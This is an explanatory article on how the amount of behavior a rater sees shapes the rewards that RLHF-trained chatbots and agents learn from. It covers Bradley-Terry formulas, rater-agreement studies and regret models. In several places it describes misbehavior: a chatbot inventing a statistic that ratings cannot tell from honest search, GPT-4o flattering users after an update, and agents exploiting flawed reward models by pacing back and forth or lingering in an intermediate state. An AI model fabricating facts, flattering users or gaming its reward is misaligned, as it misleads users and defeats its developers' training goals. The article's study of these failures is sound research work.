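# How the slice of behavior shown to a rater shapes the values an AI learns

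## What does a rater see, and how does a rating change a model?

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on judgments of their behavior. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, looks at something the system has done and scores it, or picks the better of two attempts. A training algorithm then makes the system more likely to behave in the ways the rater preferred. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works well for teaching qualities such as tact or good judgment, which people can recognize in an answer much more easily than they can define in a formula.

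A rater sees only part of an AI system's behavior, called the slice. It may be one reply, a whole conversation, a few seconds of video, one step in a long task, or only the finished result. A contractor comparing two replies on a screen typically knows little about the person who asked, and nothing about what that person did next or how the system produced its words. Developers choose the slice, and their choice can change the ratings, the reward that the algorithm learns from them, and ultimately how the trained system behaves.

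### From two replies to a trained model

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are miserable at work and asks whether they should quit. The underlying language model could answer in many ways, and it generates two replies for a rater to compare. Reply A warmly and confidently tells the user that they deserve better, should trust the feeling and should hand in their notice. Reply B asks how many months of savings the user has and suggests looking for another job before resigning. The rater reads both and chooses one.

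That choice changes the chatbot indirectly, through a second model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at OpenAI. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine replies make 36 pairs) and used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and gives a single number. The reward model learned the contractors' preferences only from these rankings. In the last stage, which did not involve the contractors, the chatbot model answered prompts from an unlabeled set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning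 algorithm adjusted the chatbot model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

To turn choices into numbers, the reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and the further r_A rises above r_B, the closer the probability comes to 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.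 Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a reply is good in absolute terms, since one reply wins even when both give bad advice.

Solving the formula for the reward gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm and P is the share of raters who prefer A. Suppose raters see only the two replies, and 60% prefer A, the kind and confident one. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or +0.41. Suppose a second group also reads what happened next. The user who got reply A resigned that week and was behind on the rent by spring, while the user who got reply B found a new job before leaving. Only 40% of this group prefer A, so the gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The percentages are invented, but a reward model would turn real ones into reward gaps in the same way. Training would favor A with the first group's ratings and B with the second's, even though both groups read the same two replies.

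How strongly the reward changes the model also depends on a penalty. A model trained only to maximize reward may drift into text that exploits the reward model's errors, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the trained model's probability for a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. The odds of A against B therefore change by a factor of e^(gap/τ), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. If a model at first gives A and B equally often, a gap of +0.41 with τ = 1 leads it to choose A in 60% of the cases where it gives one of the two, which matches the raters' split. With τ = 0.1, the factor is about 60, and the model chooses A about 98% of the time. If the gap is −0.41 instead, it chooses B about 98% of the time. Actual training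 only approximates this solution, but a modest majority among raters can still lead the model to choose one kind of reply almost every time, and which kind depends on what the raters saw.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that DPO drops the later steps of the process but keeps the human comparisons, so training still depends on the slice of behavior that raters see.

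The split among raters is itself uncertain. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled preference and form one when asked, using cues in the context. When they filtered out the most inconsistent human annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If they are right about how people answer, the slice shown to a rater determines what evidence the rater sees and also supplies the cues from which the rater forms an opinion.

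### What a slice leaves out

A slice can omit what came before the behavior, what came after it, and what happened out of view. In the job example, the user might have mentioned in an earlier message that they already have a signed offer from another employer, which would make reply A sensible and reply B's questions a waste of time. The user's answer, the resignation and the unpaid rent all come after the reply. The system may also have done things it didn't display, such as reasoning privately, searching the web or changing a file.

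The InstructGPT team at first asked contractors whether a reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would later use the text. They instead asked narrower questions that contractors could answer from the text in front of them, such as whether a reply was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

The slices in use leave different gaps:

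| Slice | What the rater sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | One reply and the message it answers | Earlier messages, everything that followed, hidden work |
| Reply with history | The reply and the messages before it | Everything that followed, hidden work |
| Whole conversation | Every message from first to last | What the user did afterwards, hidden work |
| Fragment | A short piece cut from a longer text or recording | What led up to the piece and what it led to |
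| Step | One step of an argument or task, often with the steps before it | Whether the later steps work and how the task ends |
| Whole trajectory | Every recorded state and action in one attempt at a task | Consequences after the attempt, and anything the record lacks |
| Final result | The finished answer, file or program | The route to it, including shortcuts, side effects and luck |

A single-turn rating judges one reply, with or without the conversation before it. A conversation-level rating is one verdict on the whole exchange, which the rater gives at the end, and an outcome-only rating judges only the final result. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model alongside outcome reward models, which roughly correspond to rating the final result, and process reward models, which roughly correspond to rating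 each step. *RubricForge*, the system in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), scores whole trajectories, meaning entire attempts by AI agents, to measure performance rather than to provide reward.

When a rater sees a wider slice of behavior, the rating still doesn't show which part earned it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem in a setting where people compare clips of an agent moving around obstacles. Their comparisons rank the clips but don't determine the reward for each step. Similarly, a rater who prefers one ten-reply conversation to another hasn't said which reply made the difference.

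Two behaviors that look the same in the slice get the same reward. Suppose a version of reply B adds that there are about forty openings nearby in the user's line of work. The chatbot found that number by searching in one run and made it up in another. The rater sees the same sentence both times, and the reward model's output depends only on the text it receives. The difference in reward between the honest and invented runs is therefore 0, the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, and the factor e^(0/τ) is 1, so the solution above leaves the ratio of honest to invented runs unchanged. If raters like the sentence, both kinds of run become more common.

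Inventing a number could even get higher ratings on average than searching honestly, although no rater ever preferred invention. An honest search will sometimes find only three openings, which makes for a duller reply, while an invented number can be forty every time. A developer can close this particular gap by adding an automatic check of the search log. This widens the slice, even if no person reads any more than before.

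### The slice and the horizon

The slice is easy to confuse with the optimization horizon, which is how far ahead the training algorithm counts reward when it adjusts an action. The two can come apart in either direction:

- Wide slice, short horizon: a rater scores a whole ten-reply conversation, and the algorithm uses that score to adjust only the last reply.
- Narrow slice, long horizon: a rater scores each of the ten replies alone, and the algorithm adjusts the first reply by the sum of all ten scores.

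When raters see only a narrow slice of behavior but the model is trained to maximize reward over a long horizon, a chatbot can learn to open with whatever earns praise eight replies later, though no rater has judged the conversation as a whole. The experiments of Christiano and colleagues used this setup. People compared clips of one or two seconds, while the algorithm maximized predicted reward added up over time. Such algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. At a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and at a factor of 0 only the immediate reward counts.

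InstructGPT was trained with a horizon of one reply, meaning that each episode presented one prompt, scored one reply and ended. Many RLHF methods make the same simplification and treat prompts as independent, according to Liu and colleagues. In a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the reply, so a reply's value depends partly on how it affects the rest of the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets this out formally. When the horizon is one reply, those later effects can enter training only through the rater, who either guesses them or sees them in the slice.

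### What "values" means

A chatbot's values, in the minimal sense used here, are stable dispositions that an observer infers from its behavior, such as a tendency to favor reassurance over caution across many users and many wordings of a question. Philosophers who hold a dispositional theory of mind would go further. On their view, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses, a system has beliefs and desires if its dispositions taken together are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Researchers can study how ratings change a chatbot without settling whether it has beliefs and desires.

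There is some evidence that such dispositions exist. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five language models, each under five persona instructions, including "utilitarian", "empathetic" and "corporate". The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%, so something in a model persists across prompts, though an instruction can easily outweigh it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief from some of its choices and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance, even in framings and subject areas left out of the fitting. That study concerns beliefs, not values, but it supports the same kind of inference. Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its choices. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points to persistent gaps, across generations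 of models, between what they say they would do and what they do.

One comparison about quitting a job would hardly teach a chatbot a value. Thousands might, if raters preferred confident comfort to careful questions in most of them, because the reward model would then probably score comfort highly on prompts that no rater had read. On the separate question of whose values these would be, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

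### How developers collect preferences in 2026

The usual method is still to show raters two replies side by side. Raters often mark how much better one is on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that in a conversation of several turns the rater normally judges only the reply to the final message. This is the case in the second row of the table, where the rater can see the earlier conversation but not what happens after the reply.

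Companies also collect judgments from their users, who choose between two replies during a chat or give one a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals at once. OpenAI added thumbs data to these signals in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. It says the later training aims for behavior in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which the company wrote for that purpose.

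The rater is now often a model. Human data are expensive, and many new teams avoid them altogether. Lambert estimates that a small contract, delivered over about six weeks, costs around $500,000. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a ready-made reward model and no new human labels. Its developers left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of the reward-model stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a reply met complex constraints. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model writes three to five criteria for each question and another grades the replies.

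The leading companies mostly don't make public what they show their raters. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released both all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert adds that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received.

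## How does a rating change when the rater sees less or more?

Researchers can measure how the slice affects a rating by showing different raters different amounts of the same conversation and comparing the scores. They have mostly done this to find better ways of testing chatbots. Nobody trained a chatbot on the ratings, so the experiments show only how a rater's judgment depends on what the rater sees.

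### Earlier messages

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took 40 conversations in which one person asked for a film and another, acting as a recommendation system, suggested some. They picked one of the recommender's replies from each conversation and asked crowdworkers whether the suggested film was relevant to the request (yes or no) and how useful the reply was to the user (on a three-point scale). Some raters saw none of the earlier conversation, some saw part and some saw all. Three people judged each reply in each condition.

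Raters who saw no conversation history rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. For example, if the user asks for another film like the first one, a rater who can't see which film that was has no grounds for marking the reply down. Siro and colleagues interpret the result as raters giving the recommender the benefit of the doubt.

The amount of history also changed how far raters agreed with one another. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

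κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two raters each call 70% of replies relevant, they would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

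| What raters saw of the earlier conversation | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request, quoted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The more conversation history raters saw, the more they agreed on how relevant a reply was. Users in these conversations tend to say early on what kind of film they like, so raters who read back far enough were all judging the reply against the same request.

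Usefulness ratings followed a different pattern because those raters also saw the user's next message. That message is direct feedback on the reply, which probably explains why agreement started higher. But when raters saw the full history, the feedback could contradict what came before. For example, the recommender might suggest a film the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user might then promise to watch it. Raters disagreed about whether such a suggestion was useful. Seeing the full history also changed the labels raters gave. Usefulness labels given with no history matched those given with full history for only about 15% of replies, while picking among three labels at random would produce a match a third of the time.

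Raters agreed most on both questions when they were given a very short addition. The researchers searched the opening messages for phrases such as "looking for" and showed raters the first one in which the user stated a preference. This produced more agreement than the full conversation and spared raters most of the reading. GPT-4's summaries did less well, partly because they sometimes got the order of events wrong, and raters complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions. The quoted request worked well here because what each user wanted mostly stayed the same throughout, but it would mislead raters about a user who changed their mind halfway through. High agreement also doesn't mean that the raters were right. The film seekers' own ratings weren't available, so the study couldn't determine which amount of history brought outsiders' ratings closest to theirs.

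### The user's next message

A user's next message often shows whether a reply worked. *Beyond Turing* (Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) sampled 30 replies from each of four collections of dialogue: calls to a bus information system, conversations with people looking for restaurants, and two sets of everyday conversation. Four people rated how satisfied the user would be with each reply, from 1 to 5, once after seeing only the earlier conversation and once after also seeing the user's next message.

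Raters gave 46% of the replies the same score before and after they saw the user's reaction. The score fell for 35% and rose for 19%. In one dialogue, a user asks how hard a climb will be and gets a clear, full answer, which raters first scored 5. The user then changes the subject, and the score fell to 3. In another, the bus system answers a confused caller with a seemingly irrelevant example of how to phrase a request. That reply first scored 2, but the caller responded with the street name the system needed, and the score rose to 5.

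Agreement rose in all four collections. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, rose from 0.36 to 0.62 for the bus dialogues and from 0.17 to 0.35 for one of the sets of everyday conversation. But the four raters were the paper's own authors, and they expected this result. Their second score is also still an outsider's guess at the user's satisfaction, so the 35% measures how often they lowered their scores, not how often their first scores were wrong.

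Crowdworkers later showed a similar pattern. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024), Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke randomly assigned raters to judge 100 film recommendations with or without the user's next message, and gave a language model the same two tasks. The extra message changed the crowdworkers' scores most for usefulness and interest, and the model's most for interest and relevance. Crowdworkers who didn't see the message tended to treat "relevant" and "useful" as the same thing, while those who did could see when a film fitted the request but didn't appeal to the user. Agreement improved most when the request was vague or had several parts, such as a film that is light but also thought-provoking, because the follow-up showed which part the user cared about.

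The user's reaction can also reveal an error that a rater would otherwise miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it would delete every account instead of just the inactive ones. A language model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining how to fix the error and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the comment.

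The most informative cases are those in which only the revision made with the comment fixed the error. For planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision 55% of the time when a fairly strong model had written both revisions, and 81% of the time when a much weaker model had. It could also declare a tie, which counted as a miss. For complaints from real conversations, the figures fell to 34% and 54%. These lower figures are less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also judged, in a separate step, which revisions fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed with a human check much less for the real complaints (kappa of 0.24) than for the planted errors (0.81).

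A model judge could detect the planted errors when little else differed, choosing the original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. Two full rewrites differ in dozens of places, however, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge gave too much weight to style. The user's comment would have shown the judge which differences to check.

### Each reply or the whole conversation

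Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared several ways for crowdworkers to rate chatbots, all in conversations of six turns per side. In the per-turn method, a crowdworker chatted and, after every message, chose between replies from two chatbots. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. In the per-dialogue method, a crowdworker read two finished conversations that other people had held, one with each chatbot, and picked the better speaker. In a third method, a crowdworker chatted with a single chatbot, marked each reply as it came and gave an overall score from 1 to 5 at the end.

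The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three related models: a copy without its minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version trained on Reddit posts but never fine-tuned on dialogue. They expected the full BlenderBot to be best. The table shows the share of comparisons in which raters chose it when asked which chatbot seemed more human.

| BlenderBot's opponent | Chatting, choice at each turn | Reading two transcripts | Chatting with one bot, mark for each reply | Chatting with one bot, score at the end |
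|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 79% | 77% | 52% | 59% |
| Much smaller | 54% | 61% | 52% | 66% |
| Not fine-tuned on dialogue | 93% | 54% | 62% | 73% |

The contrast is most striking in the bottom row, where people who chose replies while chatting overwhelmingly found the fine-tuned model more human, but people who read transcripts hardly distinguished it from the untuned model. Smith and colleagues suggest that the untuned model's replies often made little sense in context. Someone reading two long conversations between strangers may miss an answer that ignores the question, but the person who asked it notices at once.

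Part of that contrast comes from how the researchers counted. To get 93%, they left out the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won more of the other five turns, so winning narrowly counted as much as winning all five. Counting those turns individually gives 84%. The two groups of raters also differed in whether they took part in the conversation or only read it. People who chatted and then gave a single score at the end favored the fine-tuned model in 73% of comparisons. That method differs in other ways too, but the result suggests that taking part made the difference between the chatbots easier to notice, whether or not people rated each turn.

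The other rows show why rating every turn isn't always better. The large and small BlenderBots gave similar individual replies, and ratings of whole conversations picked up the differences slightly better. Raters even preferred the smaller model's first turn, apparently because the larger one opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often, so a system that rated only opening replies would have rewarded greetings. When the chatbots differed in reply length, it mattered more that raters saw them side by side, because longer replies stand out next to shorter ones. Rating whole conversations also helps catch repetition and contradiction. If a chatbot tells the same anecdote three times, each reply may be good on its own, and only a rater who remembers the earlier ones will notice the problem.

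Raters also don't weigh every turn equally in an overall score. When Smith and colleagues used people's marks for individual replies to predict their final scores, the later replies generally counted for more. Psychologists call this a recency effect, and it is strongest when people judge immediately afterward. But in these experiments the first turn or two were mostly greetings, and raters could barely tell the chatbots apart on them. Later replies may have counted for more because they contained more to judge. Either way, if two conversations have equally good replies overall, the one that improves could get a higher rating than the one that gets worse.

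The better-known peak-end rule, from Daniel Kahneman's research on how people remember pain and pleasure, predicts instead that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. The chatbot analysis can't test the peak's effect because it sorts replies by position, not by how strongly people felt about them.

### Users and outsiders

Contractors normally judge other people's conversations, while users judge their own. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, compared the two kinds of rating for 687 spoken conversations with a chatbot. Users rated their conversations when they finished. Annotators later marked each reply as sound or faulty and gave each conversation an overall score. A conversation's average reply mark tracked the annotators' overall score reasonably well, but not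 the user's. Later turns again influenced overall scores more than earlier ones.

Ghazarian and colleagues point out that annotators could reread the exchange, while users had only heard it and might have forgotten parts. The annotators' consistency is also less impressive if the same person marked the replies and scored the conversation, since people tend to keep their judgments consistent. Still, if users' satisfaction isn't roughly the sum of the faults an outsider would list, a reward model built from outsiders' marks on single replies would predict something other than satisfaction.

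Outsiders may also fail to see what a user wanted. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 conversations in which 11 people talked with chatbots about topics such as money, friends and politics. After each conversation, the participants compared three versions of every reply: the original, the chatbot's second attempt after learning what they had wanted, and one they had written themselves. In a small pilot with seven of the conversations, three outsiders tried to predict the participants' choices. They were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also agreed poorly with one another, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23.

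Some of that gap comes from inconsistency in the participants' own choices. One of the three outsiders had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he matched only 60% of his own earlier choices, a slightly lower rate than for other people's choices. A user's rating is evidence of what the user wanted at that moment, and even the same user may not choose the same way again.

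Emotions are also hard to judge from outside. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers said they had expressed in posts with those that other people and language models saw in them. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 (chance level) to 0.45, and the language models did better than the human readers on most emotions. A comforting reply can therefore look right to a contractor who has misjudged how the person felt.

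### Facts about the person asking

The best answer to many questions depends on who is asking. Whether coffee is good for you depends partly on your blood pressure, for example, and a rater who sees only the question has to imagine the person asking it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added details about that person. For each of 1,881 vague questions from standard chatbot tests, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Human and model raters then compared replies from three pairs of chatbots, with or without these facts.

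The cleanest comparison keeps the replies the same and changes only what the raters know. Model raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the facts, but preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with them. The leader also changed in the other two pairs, although one had started nearly tied. Human raters, who judged a sample of 100 questions for each pair, kept the same leader in all three. Their largest shift was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.1, which shrank from 21 points to 9. People's preferences did reverse in two pairs when the chatbots had also received the facts, but the chatbots had tailored their replies to those facts, so the raters were reading different text.

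Model raters also agreed with each other more when they knew more about the user, with agreement on the unchanged replies rising by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among human raters rose by 3 to 5 points, too little to be statistically reliable in this sample. Both kinds of rater gave fewer reasons about style, length or tone and more about whether the reply met the user's need. The procedure may have contributed to this shift, because human raters who saw the facts first had to check each reply against every fact. A checklist could lead people to focus on substance even if the facts on it mattered little.

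Knowing more about the user can change a rating a lot when bad advice would do harm. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots general questions about health and money. A fourth model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a person whose profile it could read. Answers that scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user fell to about 3, "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, such as those with low income, heavy debts and no one to turn to. For people with few vulnerabilities, the same answers scored at least as high as they had for the generic user.

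A second experiment tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. The researchers added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either those that users said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Even when the chatbots had these facts, the scores for vulnerable users were lower than those given by a judge that had not seen the profile. No human experts checked the judge model's scores, and a model may become more cautious when it reads about debts and isolation, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

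Giving raters more information doesn't always improve their judgments. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that explanations of a user's request consistently improved model judges' safety verdicts on one set of prompts and made no significant difference on another. Irrelevant information barely affected most judges, which suggests they don't respond to just any extra text. In *AttuneBench*, giving models a participant's mood and psychological profile didn't systematically improve their predictions of which reply the person would prefer.

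### From ratings to rewards

Raters who don't see the conversation history give more lenient ratings, but a chatbot trained on those ratings wouldn't necessarily learn to be careless. Training on comparisons depends only on the gaps between rewards, so leaving out the history affects it only if doing so raises some replies' scores more than others'.

The 40 film conversations can't show whether it does, because raters there judged one reply at a time. The experiment with the next message provides slight evidence. Scores fell for 35% of replies and rose for 19%, and adding the same bonus to every score couldn't move them in both directions, although some of this movement is probably noise in the raters' judgments. The best evidence comes from Malaviya and colleagues, whose model raters reversed their overall preference between chatbots while the replies stayed the same, though human raters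 did not.

Even a real reversal might not reach the trained model. If raters see each user's medical history but the reward model receives only the question and the reply, it can learn only which answer raters preferred on average across the users they saw, not that one answer suits people with hypertension and another suits everyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but tested only finished models. To find out whether ratings of whole conversations, or ratings made after the consequences are known, produce a different chatbot, researchers would have to train one on each kind of rating and compare how they behave.

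## What does an AI learn from ratings of short fragments?

Modern RLHF grew out of experiments with very small slices of behavior. Christiano and colleagues had people compare one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and of a program playing Atari games. They then trained the robots and the game player on these comparisons, a step that the chatbot studies in the previous section did not include.

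Short clips save raters' time. A program may need thousands of hours of play to learn a game, too much for raters to watch in full. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors judged less than 1% of the play and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. With clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

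### From clips to moments

Raters compare clips, but the training algorithm needs a reward for each moment. The reward model therefore gives every moment a number and adds up the numbers in each clip. The two totals replace the two replies' rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the numbers until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as it can. One comparison can't show how a clip's total divides among its moments, but similar moments appear in many clips. If raters keep choosing clips without a stumble over clips with one, the reward model learns to give stumbles a low number.

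With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' real scoring rules. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Backflips would be hard to define in a scoring rule. Results on games were more mixed. In Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level from human ratings, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

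Longer clips made each comparison more useful, but less useful per frame. Raters took a while to understand what was happening in short clips, while for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The team chose the shortest clips for which this was true. Single frames did much worse than clips on the robot tasks. Human confusion can't explain the difference, because that test used a simulated rater that always preferred whichever option had the higher real score. A clip covers more moments than a frame, so each comparison gives the reward model more to learn from.

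### Partial return and regret

Adding up the rewards inside a clip involves an assumption about people. Researchers call this sum the partial return, and the formula predicts choices from it alone, as if raters ignored how the clip began and where it was heading. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how far the behavior departs from the best course available. They call this departure regret. When chance plays no part, the definition is:

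regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Here V(start) is the most reward the agent could still earn from its position at the start of the clip, and V(end) is the same quantity at the end. Regret is therefore the amount of reward the agent lost the chance to earn during the clip. To get the probability that a rater prefers clip 1, subtract clip 1's regret from clip 2's and take the sigmoid of the result.

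Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. If it starts five steps away, it can score at most 10 − 5 = 5. In one clip it takes three steps toward the goal, and in another it takes three steps away from it.

| | Three steps toward the goal | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| V(start) | 5 | 5 |
| V(end) | 8 | 2 |
| Regret | 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0 | 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6 |

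The partial returns are equal, so the first account predicts that raters will split 50–50. The second predicts that sigmoid(6 − 0), or 99.8%, will choose the clip with the steps toward the goal. The 6 lost points come from the three wasted steps and the three steps needed to make up for them.

Most people would surely choose that clip too. But the agent doesn't reach the goal in either clip, so raters have to use what they know about the task to imagine the rest. If the regret account is right, people who see only a short clip are partly rating their own guess about what happens next.

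The two accounts sometimes rank a pair of clips in opposite order. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding toward a wall it hasn't yet hit with one of a car scraping the wall as it escapes a crash. The first has the higher partial return because the damage comes after the clip ends, but it also has the higher regret. The accounts also differ on luck, because regret compares an action with the best one available based on the odds rather than the result. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

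To see which account describes people better, Knox and colleagues used a game in which a van makes a delivery on a grid. Each move costs a little, the destination pays 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50. Fifty people learned the rules, played the game and then compared short routes, which gave 1,812 preferences. Using the game's true rewards, the regret formula gave the choices that people actually made an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. (These are geometric averages, converted from the paper's loss figures.)

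That difference is small, and neither formula predicts individual choices well. Pairs of routes with the same difference in partial return provide more direct evidence. In these pairs, people tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed at the end, though its position shouldn't have mattered if they judged only the reward inside a route.

The researchers also trained the van on these preferences. With few preferences, the regret formula led to near-perfect driving more often than partial return did. With many, both did, but partial return needed a second batch of comparisons that the team had collected solely to improve that formula's results. Without that batch, the van trained with partial return did worse than one that moved at random.

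### When the formula doesn't match the raters

Most training methods assume partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a method learns if people actually judge by regret. The numbers that best fit people's choices then measure how much each action loses compared with the best action available, rather than its reward. In the example, a step toward the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. The step that reaches the goal also gets 0, because it is the best move available, so the 10 points for the goal disappear.

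An agent that maximizes these numbers still walks to the goal. It may even learn faster, because it gets feedback on each step right away. Something similar may have happened in the racing game Enduro, where raters in a study by Christiano and colleagues tended to reward any progress toward passing another car. The program trained on their ratings learned to play better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score.

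The trouble arises because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predicted comparisons, which seemed harmless earlier. Suppose the reward model adds 2 to every step, so that a step toward the goal now earns 2 and a step away earns 0. An agent can then pace back and forth forever, collecting 2 points every two steps and never finishing. If the reward model subtracts a constant instead, an agent may end a task that it should have continued.

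Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters in 1,080 simulated runs, with simulated raters who judged by regret. They compared agents that added up the learned numbers as rewards with agents that always chose the action with the highest number. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the bias toward or against ending the task correctly predicted which agent did better. Extending the clips past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra moment, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Christiano and colleagues had already removed early endings from their tasks, which made the problem less likely.

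*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the mismatch can be much more harmful. The paper assumes that raters judge a fragment by the reward in it plus the reward they expect afterward. The standard method can then give a high reward to situations that are valuable only because they lead to something else.

In one example, an agent spends most of its time waiting. Occasionally it can enter an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there move on to a goal with a large reward M before it has to wait again. If the wait lasts 50 steps on average and the reward model mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, an agent that always goes on to the goal receives roughly M/50 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state receives M/20 per step, so training favors staying. Under the true reward, the agent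 that stays loses 1 at every step and never reaches the goal, which is the worst possible result.

The two papers reach different conclusions largely because their reward models score different things. In Knox and colleagues' analysis, the reward model scores an action in a situation, so standing still in a promising place counts as a wasted move. In Marklund and colleagues' example, it scores the situation alone, so the agent keeps earning reward as long as it stays there. Both papers study tiny artificial worlds, and neither shows how often the problem occurs in large systems.

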